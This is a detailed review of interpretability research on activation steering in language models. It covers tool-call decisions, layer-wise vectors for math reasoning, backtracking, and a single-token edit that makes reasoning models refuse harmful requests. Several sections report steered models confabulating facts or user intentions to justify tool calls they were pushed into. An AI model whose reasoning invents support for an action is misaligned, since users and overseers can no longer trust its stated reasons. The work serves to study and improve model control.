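
GLM-Z1-9B had no non-thinking mode in this setup. Most flip rates rose steadily with steering strength, but the flip rate for suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call stayed at about 10% at every strength.

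The 49% figure for Qwen3-4B doesn't match the paper's analysis of reasoning length, which counts 45 flips and 55 resisting cases in the same setting. The other seven counts match. Both 45% and 49% are far above the 18% without thinking.

### Why thinking mode may be easier to steer

Esakkiraja and colleagues describe thinking mode as consistently more steerable. The difference is large in three of the four comparisons, and it grows with steering strength. At strength 4, injection on When2Call flipped 16% of decisions with thinking and 14% without. At strength 12, it flipped 62% and 29%. In the fourth comparison, suppression on BFCL, the two modes were tied at strength 8 and only six points apart at strength 12, which could be chance with 100 examples.

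Their paper doesn't test why thinking makes a difference. Two explanations, neither of them a finding of the paper, fit the design equally well.

The reasoning may carry the edit's effect forward. Early in its reasoning, a steered model might write that the user probably wants a certain tool, then build on that sentence. It can't do this without a reasoning block.

Or thinking mode may simply involve more edits. With thinking off, the model decides almost immediately after the prompt. With thinking on, it first writes hundreds of tokens, and the experimenter applies the edit at every one. In the When2Call cases where injection succeeded, the steered reasoning averaged 735 tokens. Each of those tokens leaves altered keys and values in the cache, so by the time the model finishes reasoning, it could be pushed much further toward calling a tool, regardless of what it wrote.

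In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the examples that flipped had longer reasoning before steering, on average, than those that resisted. The averages were 420 and 158 tokens for injection in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, but almost equal in one GLM-Z1-9B setting. The pattern could arise because more tokens mean more edits. It could also arise because a model writes more when a decision is close, and a close decision should be easier to flip.

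One way to separate the explanations would be to leave thinking on but edit only a small, fixed number of tokens. Another would be to edit the reasoning but not the final response. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which steers models toward emotions such as fear and studies how they make risky choices, includes a condition of the second kind.

### Invented reasons for steered calls

In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, the user writes "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it has no way to play music and tells the user so. With injection at strength 12, it again notes that the request is about playing music and not about volume, but then treats the volume function as the way to play the song and calls it with the volume set to 100.

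The steered reasoning contains a bad step, and the call follows logically from it. That step may have caused the call, or the edit, which was active at every word, may have pushed the model toward both the step and the call.

Suppression tends to produce doubt instead. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model expresses doubt about whether the tool needs a state as well as a city. It writes 2.87 times as much reasoning as before steering and ends by asking the user for more information. On a weather request for Quintana Roo, it expresses similar doubts and writes 3.57 times as much reasoning, but makes the same call as before.

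The averages for Qwen3-4B on When2Call show the same difference:

| Steering and outcome | Reasoning tokens before | Reasoning tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, flipped | 537 | 741 |
| Suppression, resisted | 208 | 477 |
| Injection, flipped | 420 | 735 |
| Injection, resisted | 158 | 156 |

Suppression lengthened the reasoning whether or not it worked, while injection lengthened it only when it worked. The pattern in GLM-Z1-9B was less regular. Steering at these strengths clearly changes the reasoning, not only the final choice, but this doesn't establish whether the changed reasoning is what flips the decision.

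Esakkiraja and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with its unsteered counterpart and put the change into one of six categories:

- **Seamless divergence:** the response argues fluently for a different action.
- **Confabulated support:** it invents facts, input values or user intentions.
- **Constraint override:** it acknowledges a problem, such as an unsuitable tool, then dismisses it with a weak reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the "Baby Shark" response as an example.
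- **Inflated deliberation:** it hedges or re-evaluates much more.
- **Decision instability:** it argues for one action and then shifts toward another.
- **No meaningful difference:** only the surface wording changes.

The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of examples, depending on the setting. Across the four injection settings, they agreed on the category of 161 flipped responses, 156 of which were confabulated support or constraint override. Across the four suppression settings, they agreed on 88, and only 4 fell into those two categories. Invented reasons are therefore much more common when steering induces a call than when it prevents one.

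Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises the flip. "Rationalises" implies that the decision came before the reasons, but the judges saw only the text, so their categories can't establish that order. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction. Confabulated support, as defined, is hard to avoid in some cases. Nearly half of the When2Call questions where a call is wrong lack a required piece of information, so a model that calls the tool anyway has to make something up. As with the confabulated yes-or-no answers, the invention could have caused the flip or resulted from it.

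### Whether the early state causes the call

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the decision can be read early, that the direction can change the decision, and that the early state itself causes the action.

The probes support early readability on these two benchmarks, with the reservations above about what they read.

The flip rates are evidence that the tool-call direction causally affects the decision, mainly because of a control. To rule out general disruption, Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with an unrelated vector of similar size, which separates true from false answers in ProntoQA, a set of logic questions. It flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. The control may not match the main edit exactly, because they describe applying it "during generation", whereas the main edit also covers the prompt. It's still good evidence that the flips depend on which direction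 is used.

The experiments don't show that the early state causes the action when the model reasons. The vector comes from the state at the last prompt token, but the edit also changes the states at every later token. Those later edits might be enough to flip the decision even if that first state were unedited.

There is much more direct evidence without reasoning. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, using pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. When they copied the layer 24 state at the last prompt token from the "write" request into the "discuss" request, the model opened a tool call every time. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of state, once, at that token only, had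 the same effect, and subtracting it from "write" requests stopped every call.

Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, which makes a clean result more likely. They therefore also tested the vector on long customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A single edit induced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text and suppressed 36.7% of its calls. A random vector of the same length induced no calls and suppressed 1.5%.

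In non-thinking mode, the first token after the prompt opens the tool call, so the model selects its output directly from the state at the end of the prompt. With thinking on, that token only begins the reasoning, so a single edit to the same state would have to affect the call through everything the model writes and stores in between.

In Qwen3-4B, the model that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, one edit by Gong and colleagues suppressed every call on a set of requests that only implied the need for a tool. The prompts, vectors and layers differ, so this result isn't directly comparable with the low flip rates without thinking. But a decision made without reasoning is evidently not hard to change in general, and the gap between flip rates with and without thinking may be partly specific to one vector and its strength.

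### Tool-call rates and the depth of the edit

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, steered the same questions both toward and away from calling a tool, which shows more clearly how much control such a vector has. They ranked questions by the probability the model gave to the token that opens a tool call. They then took the average state at the last prompt token for the top 10% of questions, subtracted the average for the bottom 10%, and added the resulting vector at every position.

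An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions without steering, on none at α = −2 and on 82% at α = 2. Four other models went from 0% to 100% over the same range. The added calls in Qwen3-4B were mostly on questions about obscure subjects, which the model often got wrong from memory, and steering largely preserved its choice of tool. With live web search, its accuracy on obscure factual questions rose from 29% to 56%. The five models included GPT-OSS 20B, where the yes-or-no vector of Cox and colleagues had a negligible effect. But Chen and colleagues note that the decision becomes readable in reasoning-first models only if they skip their reasoning, so these results don't measure how well the vector would work when the model reasons first.

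Adding a vector to the state shows the effect of pushing it along a direction, but not whether the model itself uses that direction. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the state's component along it. The removal raised the share of questions for which Gemma-4-E4B searched the web from 95% to 99% for obscure subjects and from 69% to 97% for well-known ones. The model's own variation along the direction had evidently been limiting unnecessary searches.

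The evidence is weaker in Qwen3-4B. Moving the component's fixed value from two standard deviations below its mean to three above raised the call rate only from 1% to 16%. The paper suggests that the decision also depends on other features of each question, which no longer match the component once its value is fixed. Another possible explanation is that adding the vector at α = 2 pushes the state further than three standard deviations.

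They then repeated the edit at each layer of Qwen3-4B and measured the change in the log-probability of the token that opens a call. Below layer 7, even strong edits changed it by less than 2 nats, a factor of about seven in probability. Edits at layers 21 to 24 gave the most reliable control. At layer 22, the log-probability spanned 37 nats between α = −4 and α = 4, or about sixteen orders of magnitude in probability.

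Above these layers, the effects were large but erratic. At layer 27, α = −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6 nats, while the stronger α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9. Chen and colleagues infer from this irregular pattern that the model has already computed the decision by then, and that later edits act increasingly on the output scores. They don't test this directly, but it fits the fact that last-layer edits can change only the scores. Strong edits this late might also produce states that the remaining layers handle unpredictably.

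### Editing only where the model names its next step

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, steers only the choice of output. The models write their work under headings such as "### Reasoning", "### Code" and "### Search". After writing "###", the model picks the word that determines whether it reasons further or uses a tool. Chen and colleagues edit only the state at "###". Their vector is the average state there before "Reasoning" minus the average before a tool heading, so adding it discourages tool use.

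On mathematics questions, this cut the average number of tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.55 to 0.13 in Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Llama's accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%, but Mistral-Small's fell from 76.0% to 65.4%. On questions that needed current information, suppression was weaker and reduced accuracy more, and in Mistral-Nemo it didn't reduce tool use.

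The edit doesn't change the reasoning before the first edited heading, so changing that reasoning can't be necessary for changing the next step. Later steps are harder to interpret because a model that writes "Reasoning" instead of "Code" then writes different text, and both that text and the altered state at "###", which stays in the cache, can affect them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the edit only makes the word "Code" less likely. When they renamed that heading to "Action_B" in Llama-3.1-8B, the same vector still removed 70.3% of tool calls. It removed 63.9% when the model had to name its actions in JSON, a structured data format, without any such heading. But a vector computed from the JSON version removed only 15.5% of calls under the original headings, so the effect depends partly on format.

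In Llama-3.1-70B, the direction that best revealed the model's next step was less effective for steering than another direction. A trained probe separated "Code" from "Reasoning" headings perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but steering along its direction left an average of 1.235 tool calls per question. The difference between averages had an AUC of 0.945, but steering along it left an average of only 0.235 calls. Similarly, Ke and colleagues found that editing the neurons their probe relied on most did no better than control edits. Esakkiraja and colleagues also read the decision with a trained probe but steer with a difference between averages, so their probe scores and flip rates may describe different directions.

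## Steering mathematical reasoning at different layers

The yes-or-no and tool-call experiments used vectors computed from averages of a model's internal states, and measured how often an answer or action changed. Sinii and colleagues instead trained a vector for one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and measured how many mathematics problems the steered model solved. Their results therefore show how much an edit at each layer can do by itself.

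### Training a vector for one layer

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32. During training, the model samples several solutions to each problem in DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and a program checks the final answers. RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. It then adjusts the vector, but not the model's weights, to make the better solutions more likely.

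The model adds the same finished vector at its layer for every token, whatever the text, so the edit is continuous.

Sinii and colleagues tested the vectors on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. They report the unweighted average of the six scores, so a small competition set counts as much as MATH500 with its 500 problems. The table gives this average, in percent, for greedy decoding and for sampling.

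| Where the vector acts | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.8 | 14.3 | 21.5 | 11.7 |
| First layer | 37.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 21.1 |
| A middle layer | 43.3 | about 40 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Next-to-last layer | 39.6 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 20.1 |
| Last layer | 38.7 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 14.7 |
| All layers, trained together | 42.6 | 42.9 | 25.8 | 26.1 |

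The middle layer here is layer 14 in Qwen and layer 10 in Llama, counting from 0. Vectors at the middle layers generally worked best in both models.

The size of the gains depends heavily on the baseline. The unsteered Qwen model scores more than 10 points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, so a vector that only made the model less random would show a large gain over the sampled baseline. Sinii and colleagues think single vectors fall short of the all-layer result under sampling because they can't reduce this randomness enough. With greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, four single-layer vectors in Qwen slightly beat the all-layer result.

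Accuracy by layer also doesn't show where the model reasons. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached 31.4% and 33.4% with greedy decoding, while the one at layer 25 reached 40.8%. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to a normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the state before the layer uses it. Training the vector just after that step closed the gap.

### An opening word from the last layer

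The last-layer vector in Qwen raised sampled accuracy from 14.3% to 30.4%, more than half the gain from steering all layers. Like any last-layer edit, it left the cache unchanged and could affect only which token the model picked.

Sinii and colleagues multiplied the steering vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final state into token scores, to find out which tokens the vector favours. "To" ranked highest, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 to the vector. They then compared the model's output probabilities with and without the vector on 256 prompts. The probability of "To" increased the most, mainly at the first generated token.

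A vector added at every token can still act mainly on the first, because the softmax turns a fixed increase in a word's score into a fixed multiplication of its odds. This makes a large difference only where the word was already plausible. Suppose the vector raises the score of "To" by 4, which multiplies its odds by about 55. If "To" had a 10% chance before, it now has an 86% chance. If it had a chance of one in a million, as it might in the middle of an equation, it now has a chance of about one in 18,000, and the model still almost never writes it.

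In the averages that Sinii and colleagues report, writing "To" into the prompt without steering gained 10 to 11 points under both greedy decoding and sampling. The steering vector gained 13.9 points under greedy decoding, so the prefix recovered about three quarters of that gain, as they state. Under sampling the vector gained 16.1 points, so the prefix recovered closer to two thirds.

The prefix guarantees an opening "To", while the vector only makes it more likely, so the gain that the prefix doesn't recover probably comes from the vector's effect on other tokens. The experiment doesn't establish why "To" helps, though a solution that opens with "To find" or "To solve" may be more likely to set out a method.

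The gain of 10 to 11 points came from one word in one mathematics model, and the result is much weaker in Llama. Llama's last-layer vector aligns only weakly with any one token. The highest cosine similarity is 0.12, and the top tokens are variants of "final" and "Step". The vector's effect is again concentrated on the first generated token, where it makes "Step" more likely. But adding "Step" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy only from 21.5% to 22.4% with greedy decoding, and from 11.7% to 13.4% with sampling.

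### Depth in the model and position in the text

In Qwen, a last-layer edit that acted only on token selection changed the whole solution because it acted at the first word, and the model wrote everything else after that word. The same kind of edit at an answer letter would change the letter but not the reasoning before it. An edit's layer and its position in the output are separate choices, so showing that an edit only favours certain tokens doesn't show that the reasoning is unaffected.

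An edit at the last layer can act only by changing which word the model writes, much as replacing a reasoning token by hand would. It fails when the model would have written the favoured word anyway, as happened with the tool names that began with "get".

When added one layer earlier, the vector has only one layer left to pass through. Sinii and colleagues tested which part of that layer the vector depends on by adding it at different points within the layer. In Qwen, the vector kept more than half of its gain when they added it just before the MLP, bypassing attention. They recovered the rest by adding it to the values of one attention head. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head did little.

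This might look like evidence for the cache route, since values are part of what the cache stores. A short calculation shows why it isn't. A head's output is the weighted average Σaⱼvⱼ, with weights that add up to 1. If steering adds the same constant c to the value at every position, then

Σaⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σaⱼvⱼ + c

The output shifts by c no matter which tokens the head attends to, so adding c after attention would give the same result. The derivation ignores normalisation, but Sinii and colleagues checked the conclusion by training a vector on the state after attention. That vector reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original's 37.5%. An edit at a single position would behave differently, because only that position's value would contain c, and each later token would receive c in proportion to its attention weight on that position.

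The steering vector at the next-to-last layer also promotes a wider range of tokens than the one at the last layer. It raises the probability of "To" at the start of paragraphs, of "calculations" relative to "solution", and of line breaks and Python comment markers. Sinii and colleagues suggest that avoiding "solution" may keep the model from finishing too early.

### What happens to an early edit higher up

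Sinii and colleagues found that the change an early edit causes ends up almost at right angles to the vectors trained for later layers. In Qwen, the change from the first layer's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the vector trained for the next layer, 0.14 with the one for layer 7, and 0.05 or less with those for layers 17 to 26. An early vector evidently doesn't work by turning into the later layers' trained vectors as its effect passes through the model.

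However, "almost at right angles" describes distant layers better than neighbouring ones. The similarity between adjacent layers in the middle of Qwen was often around 0.5.

Sinii and colleagues also found that, in Llama, the average change in the final state pointed in a similar direction whichever layer they steered, except the last. Steering the last layer produced a different change, which they interpret as a different mechanism. This fits the accuracy results under sampling, where the last-layer vector was by far the least useful for Llama.

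They also combined separately trained vectors. In Qwen, the vectors for layers 14 and 25 each reached about 40% under sampling, and together they nearly matched the all-layer result. Vectors from neighbouring layers often interfered with each other. For example, the vectors for layers 29 and 30 in Llama scored 21.1% and 20.0% alone but 12.3% together, barely above the unsteered model. The most useful edit at one layer evidently depends on the edits already made at other layers.

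These results don't measure how an edit spreads to later tokens. The similarities track a change up through the layers while the model adds the vector at every position, so the change at any one token combines the edit made there with whatever attention brought in from earlier edited tokens. Separating the two would require editing one position and then examining later, unedited positions.

### Reading a vector with the logit lens

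The logit lens multiplies an internal state or a steering vector by the unembedding matrix. A model normally applies this matrix only after its last layer, but the logit lens applies it at an earlier one. This gives a list of the tokens that the state or vector would favour if the remaining layers were skipped.

At the last layer, that condition holds. The reading of "To" describes almost exactly how the vector changes the scores, apart from a final normalisation step that Sinii and colleagues left out. They also confirmed the reading with output probabilities and the prefix. At lower layers, the reading becomes less reliable for several reasons.

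Later layers may change or overwrite the information the lens reveals. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the lens shows what information is present in a state, not what the model will write or what it uses internally. Early layers may also represent information in a different form from the one the unembedding matrix was trained to decode. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that rare tokens dominate the lens's top predictions in early layers, most likely because the vocabulary contains so many of them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens systematically favours some tokens more than the model's final output does.

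That last paper offers a correction, the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. That training makes it a tool for guessing what the model will predict, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the learned translation may hide intermediate steps of the computation.

In the earlier *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors at all layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct together and compared each one with the vocabulary. The layer 30 vector matched connectives such as "because" and "therefore", and the layer 17 vector matched words about correctness. The layer 2 vector matched programming terms and the names of people and places, and they link these names to the ones that appear in word problems. They acknowledge that later layers may transform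 the signal, so the reading at layer 30 is plausible, but the one at layer 2 comes from the part of the model where comparison with the vocabulary is least trustworthy.

### A backtracking vector that doesn't point to "Wait"

A steering vector can also make a model write a particular word without pointing toward that word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a reasoning model drops a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning-distilled model that responded poorly to the cognitive-bias vectors.

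They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in the model's reasoning. They then averaged the states roughly 8 to 13 tokens before those sentences began and subtracted the average state over all the reasoning. The states came from Llama 3.1 8B, the reasoning model's base model, as it processed the same text. Adding the resulting vector during generation made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but had no such effect on the base model. Vectors from around layer 10 of 32 worked best.

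Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the vector simply boosts the word. They averaged the scores that each layer's vector gave to tokens containing "wait" or "but". The vectors computed from the base model's early and middle layers, including the effective one at layer 10, did not favour these tokens. Vectors from later layers favoured them but steered less well. In Qwen, by contrast, the last-layer vector directly favoured the word that produced most of its benefit.

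This rules out the simplest explanation, that the vector passes unchanged to the output and makes "Wait" more likely there. The later layers could still convert the vector into something that makes "Wait" more likely. The failure to steer the base model suggests that they do something like this, because only the reasoning model's layers turn the same vector into backtracking.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is better suited to such cases. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the state alters the final states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. So it could detect a direction that leads to "Wait" only after further processing, or some words later. It averages over both, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the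 model, which is about where layer 10 of 32 lies.

It is still unclear what the backtracking vector represents. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they explored whether it represents an abstract concept such as uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. The direction was present in much of the model's ordinary reasoning, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the effect was much smaller than the vector's.

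Ward and colleagues argue that the vector captures something that leads to backtracking, because they derive it from text the model writes before it backtracks. But they add it throughout generation, so it is also active when the model chooses "Wait". Steering only the sentence before "Wait" would show whether the earlier state is enough to cause backtracking.

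## One edit early in the reasoning, followed by free generation

When an experimenter edits one early token and then stops, the edit can affect the answer only through the text or the cache. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) edits a single state near the start of the reasoning block, then lets the model write the rest of its reasoning and its answer freely. The method is meant to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests more often. The paper also includes an experiment that separates the effect of the edited state from that of the next word it makes the model write.

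### The models, the direction and the judge

All three models learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1. Two are Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third, used in most of the controlled tests, is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which responded poorly to the cognitive-bias vectors but well to the backtracking vector. Zhang and colleagues count reasoning tokens from zero, so t0 is the first token and t2, their main edit site, is the third.

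The steering vector starts as the model's average state at t2 in safe texts minus its average state there in unsafe ones. These averages come from running the model over 170 pairs of fixed texts, each pair containing one safe and one unsafe response to the same request, including the reasoning. Most pairs contribute nothing to the difference because the first three reasoning tokens are identical in 123 of them, which makes the states at t2 identical too.

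They then trained the vector, δ, on 32 of the pairs. For each text, training lowers the loss

L = ±N(δ) + λ‖δ‖²/d

Here N(δ) is the average negative log-likelihood of the reasoning tokens after t2, with δ added at t2. It is high when the model assigns the text low probability. The sign is plus for safe texts and minus for unsafe ones, so training makes safe reasoning more likely and unsafe reasoning less likely. The second term keeps the vector short, where d is the number of dimensions in the state and λ is 0.01. The loss does not include the final answers.

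At test time, the Llama model writes its first three reasoning tokens unsteered. The experimenter then adds δ once, at layer 20 of the third token, and the model samples the rest. The full method applies the edit only when a simple classifier classifies the request as harmful. Without the classifier, the model refused 10.67% of harmless instructions instead of 5.33%. Zhang and colleagues turned the classifier off for the experiments on position and on the next word, so the edit applied to every request.

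Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, classified the reasoning and the answer separately. An output counted as safe only if both parts passed and it had the right structure, so an output that worked through the details of a crime and then refused to help counted as unsafe. Because the score combines both parts, it doesn't show how much the answer alone improved.

On 273 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the full method raised the share of safe outputs from 29.06% to 82.05%. On 450 requests derived from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the share rose from 47.48% to 74.96%, though these requests come from the same source as the training prompts. A person also rated 100 pairs of outputs from each set. In those ratings, the gain was similar on StrongREJECT, from 33% to 87% safe, but smaller on SORRY-Bench, from 41% to 63%.

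The steered model mostly refuses outright. When asked for a guide to identity theft, the unsteered model wrote one in six sections "for educational purposes", while the steered model declined and offered advice on protecting personal information. The edit seems to bring out refusals the model could already produce. In 77% of the 447 StrongREJECT responses that steering turned from unsafe to safe, the answer's opening words were closer to the model's own unsteered refusals than to the training answers.

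### How the gain depends on position

Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate vector for each of the first five positions. In the Llama model, these edits changed the share of safe StrongREJECT outputs by +6.35 points at t0, +40.90 at t1, +49.69 at t2, 0.00 at t3 and −1.83 at t4. It looks as if the model can no longer be steered after its third word.

But a poor result at t3 could also mean that the vector trained there was poor. They tested this by swapping vectors between positions, after scaling them to the same length. The t2 vector gained 45.42 points at t3, while the t3 vector lost 1.10 points at t2. So the state at t3 could be steered, and the poor result came from the vector trained there. When they repeated the training three times, the gain at t2 was always about 49 points, but at t3 it was −0.49, +6.35 and +28.57. When edit sites are compared using a new vector at each one,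 an unlucky training run can easily look like a property of the site.

They then used the t2 vector at nine positions, always at the same length. The table shows the gain in safe outputs, in percentage points, and the token that the unsteered model most often writes at each of the first five positions.

| Edit position | Usual token | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | "Okay" | +7.81 | +3.93 |
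| t1 | comma | +55.19 | +28.96 |
| t2 | "so" | +49.45 | +26.15 |
| t3 | "I" | +45.42 | +26.96 |
| t4 | "'m" | +27.47 | +18.22 |
| t5 | – | +38.95 | +17.41 |
| t6 | – | +8.30 | +7.63 |
| t7 | – | +10.87 | +7.41 |
| t8 | – | +12.21 | +10.81 |

On StrongREJECT, edits at t1 through t5 gave gains of 27 to 55 points, while edits at t6 through t8 gave only 8 to 12. An edit at t0 was as weak as the late ones, so the gains didn't decline smoothly, and editing earlier wasn't always better.

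The edit at t0 may have had a weak effect partly because the next token is predictable. In all 819 unsteered StrongREJECT runs, the second token was a comma, so an edit at t0 has little chance of changing it. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the word "so" follows the comma in 99.76% of runs, yet the edit at the comma had the largest effect.

The sweep shows only where this vector works. The vector came from t2 and may suit the states around t2 better than later ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't train vectors for t6 to t8, and they acknowledge that other kinds of edits might work on later states. Steering also worked at the boundary between the prompt and the reasoning, where a vector trained for that position produced 78.02% safe outputs in a single run, about as many as an edit at t2.

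### Why a forced opening moves the peak

The Llama model usually starts its reasoning with "Okay, so I'm" or something similar, which makes it hard to separate a token's position from its wording. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues forced the model to begin with a different phrase, then applied the same edit at each of the next nine positions.

| Forced opening | Best edit position | Safe without the edit | Safe with the edit |
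|---|---|---|---|
| None | t1 | 28.21% | 83.39% |
| "First," | t5 | 64.22% | 76.43% |
| "Initially," | t5 | 65.45% | 80.34% |
| "First, let me think." | t9 | 78.27% | 85.84% |

The first two phrases take up two tokens and the third takes up six. After all three, the best place to edit was the fourth token the model wrote by itself, so it came later in the reasoning when the forced phrase was longer. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the edit's strength depends on where the model makes its opening move, the choice of words that sets the direction of the response, and a forced phrase delays that move.

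After "First,", the gain was 12.21 points at the fourth token and 11.97 at the fifth, so the two positions were effectively tied. Without a forced phrase, the best position was the second token, so the peak isn't always the same distance from the start of free writing.

The forced phrases also had a large effect without any steering. None of them mentions safety or refusal, yet "First," alone raised the share of safe outputs by 36 percentage points. The edit therefore had fewer unsafe outputs to reduce, and it also reduced them by a smaller proportion, 34% to 43% with a forced phrase compared with 77% without one.

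### Why risk is easiest to read after the best place to edit

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the unsteered Llama model's state, whether its output would be unsafe. On StrongREJECT, the AUC was 0.648 from the prompt alone, 0.714 at t2 and 0.750 at t4, but the gain from the fixed vector fell from 49.45 points at t2 to 27.47 at t4. Choosing between t2 and t4 by probe score would therefore have selected the position where steering worked less well. The rise in AUC was less general than the fall in steering gain, since the AUC on the SORRY-Bench requests was about 0.68 at both positions.

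A likely reason for the mismatch is that the choices the model has already made help a probe predict the outcome but leave less for an edit to change. By t4, the model has written the word that starts its first clause, and that word helps predict how the response will end. The state then contains more information about the outcome, but editing that state may no longer change the word. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

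In the tool-use experiments with section headings, reading and steering came apart between two directions at one position. Here they come apart between positions.

### Separating the edited state from the next word

An edit at t2 changes the state stored for that token, and it may also change the token that follows. To find out which of these makes the response safer, Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of each response from the Llama model. In a typical case, they look like this:

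- **No edit:** the model writes "Okay, so" and continues with "I".
- **Full edit:** they add the vector at "so", and the model continues with "the".
- **Next token only:** they don't add the vector, but they put "the" after "Okay, so".
- **State only:** they add the vector at "so", but they put "I" after it, as in the version without an edit.

After this one token, the model continues freely in every version. Running all four versions on the 723 harmful requests with three random seeds each gave 8,676 outputs. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of safe outputs relative to no edit.

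| Version | Edited state at t2 | Next token | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | yes | steered | +50.67 | +27.33 |
| Next token only | no | steered | +49.57 | +26.81 |
| State only | yes | original | −0.24 | +0.74 |

Changing one word by hand worked almost as well as steering. Restoring the original word while keeping the edited state removed essentially all the benefit.

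Zhang and colleagues summarise this by attributing about 98% of the gain to the changed token. The figure is the gain from the token alone divided by the gain from the full edit:

49.57 / 50.67 = 0.978 on StrongREJECT

26.81 / 27.33 = 0.981 on the SORRY-Bench requests

On StrongREJECT, the full edit produced a net increase of 415 safe responses out of 819. The token alone produced a net increase of 406, or 98% as many, and the state alone produced a net decrease of 2. Because these are net changes across the whole set, the full edit and the token alone may have made different responses safe, especially since the model samples its words at random. The gap of nine responses between them is also small enough to be chance.

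In a check with one random seed, steering changed the next token in 256 of 272 usable pairs, always from "I" to "the". The experiment therefore largely tests a single substitution, "Okay, so the" for "Okay, so I".

Why this substitution matters so much is an open question. "Okay, so I'm" may tend to lead into reasoning written from the point of view of someone who wants to carry out the request, while "Okay, so the" may lead into a description of the user and the request, which leaves more room to object. An experimenter could test this guess by comparing several openings of each kind without steering.

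### What the four versions show about the routes

The version that changes only the token doesn't alter the state at t2, so steering puts nothing in the cache, and the gain must come from the text route. The state-only version tests the cache route. The altered keys and values for "so" stay in the cache and could change what the model writes later, but they made no measurable difference to safety.

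The full edit therefore acts first through the direct route, raising the score of "the" above that of "I". The new word then enters the text, and the model builds a different response on it. In a sense, this edit steers a choice of output, but the output is an early word of the reasoning, much as the last-layer mathematics vector mainly promoted an opening "To". An edit can thus change the whole course of the reasoning even when its only lasting effect on the model's state comes through the new word.

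Three other results from the same study fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues kept the text fixed, the edit's effect on the output probabilities faded almost immediately. The effect, measured by KL divergence (0 when two sets of probabilities are the same), was 0.093 for the token right after the edit, 0.001 for the next one and 0.0002 for the one after that. This test used a vector less than a tenth as long as the main experiment's, so the effect of a full-strength edit might last longer.

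The second result comes from a single run that compared edits at t2 in layers 9, 17, 20, 25 and 32, each with its own vector. All five produced between 77% and 82% safe StrongREJECT outputs, compared with 27% without steering. The edit at layer 32, the last layer, produced 79% safe outputs, even though it can't alter the cache if the vector is added to that layer's output.

Third, the effect of the edit's strength looks like a threshold. Before training, the difference between averages produced 36% safe outputs at half strength, barely above the 31% without steering, but 81% at full strength. The trained vector already reached 77% at half strength, and quadrupling its length only raised this to 80%. We'd expect this pattern if the edit only has to change one word, since an edit below the threshold would usually leave that word the same and extra strength above it would add little.

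### How far the result extends

The four versions cover one model, one layer and one position, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to that setting. There are good reasons not to assume that 98% of the effect of other early edits also passes through the next word.

The opening of this model's reasoning unusually favours the text route, because the model almost always writes the same few words and an alternative to one of them leads to much safer responses. Where no such alternative exists, an edit might change no words or have to work through the cache. The position sweep includes possible examples, such as the 39-point gain at t5, but Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the four versions there.

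Their training method may also favour vectors that work by changing the next word. The loss falls with any increase in the probability of safe reasoning over a fixed text. If an edit's effect on later tokens fades within a few words, most of the possible improvement is in the probability of the token right after the edit.

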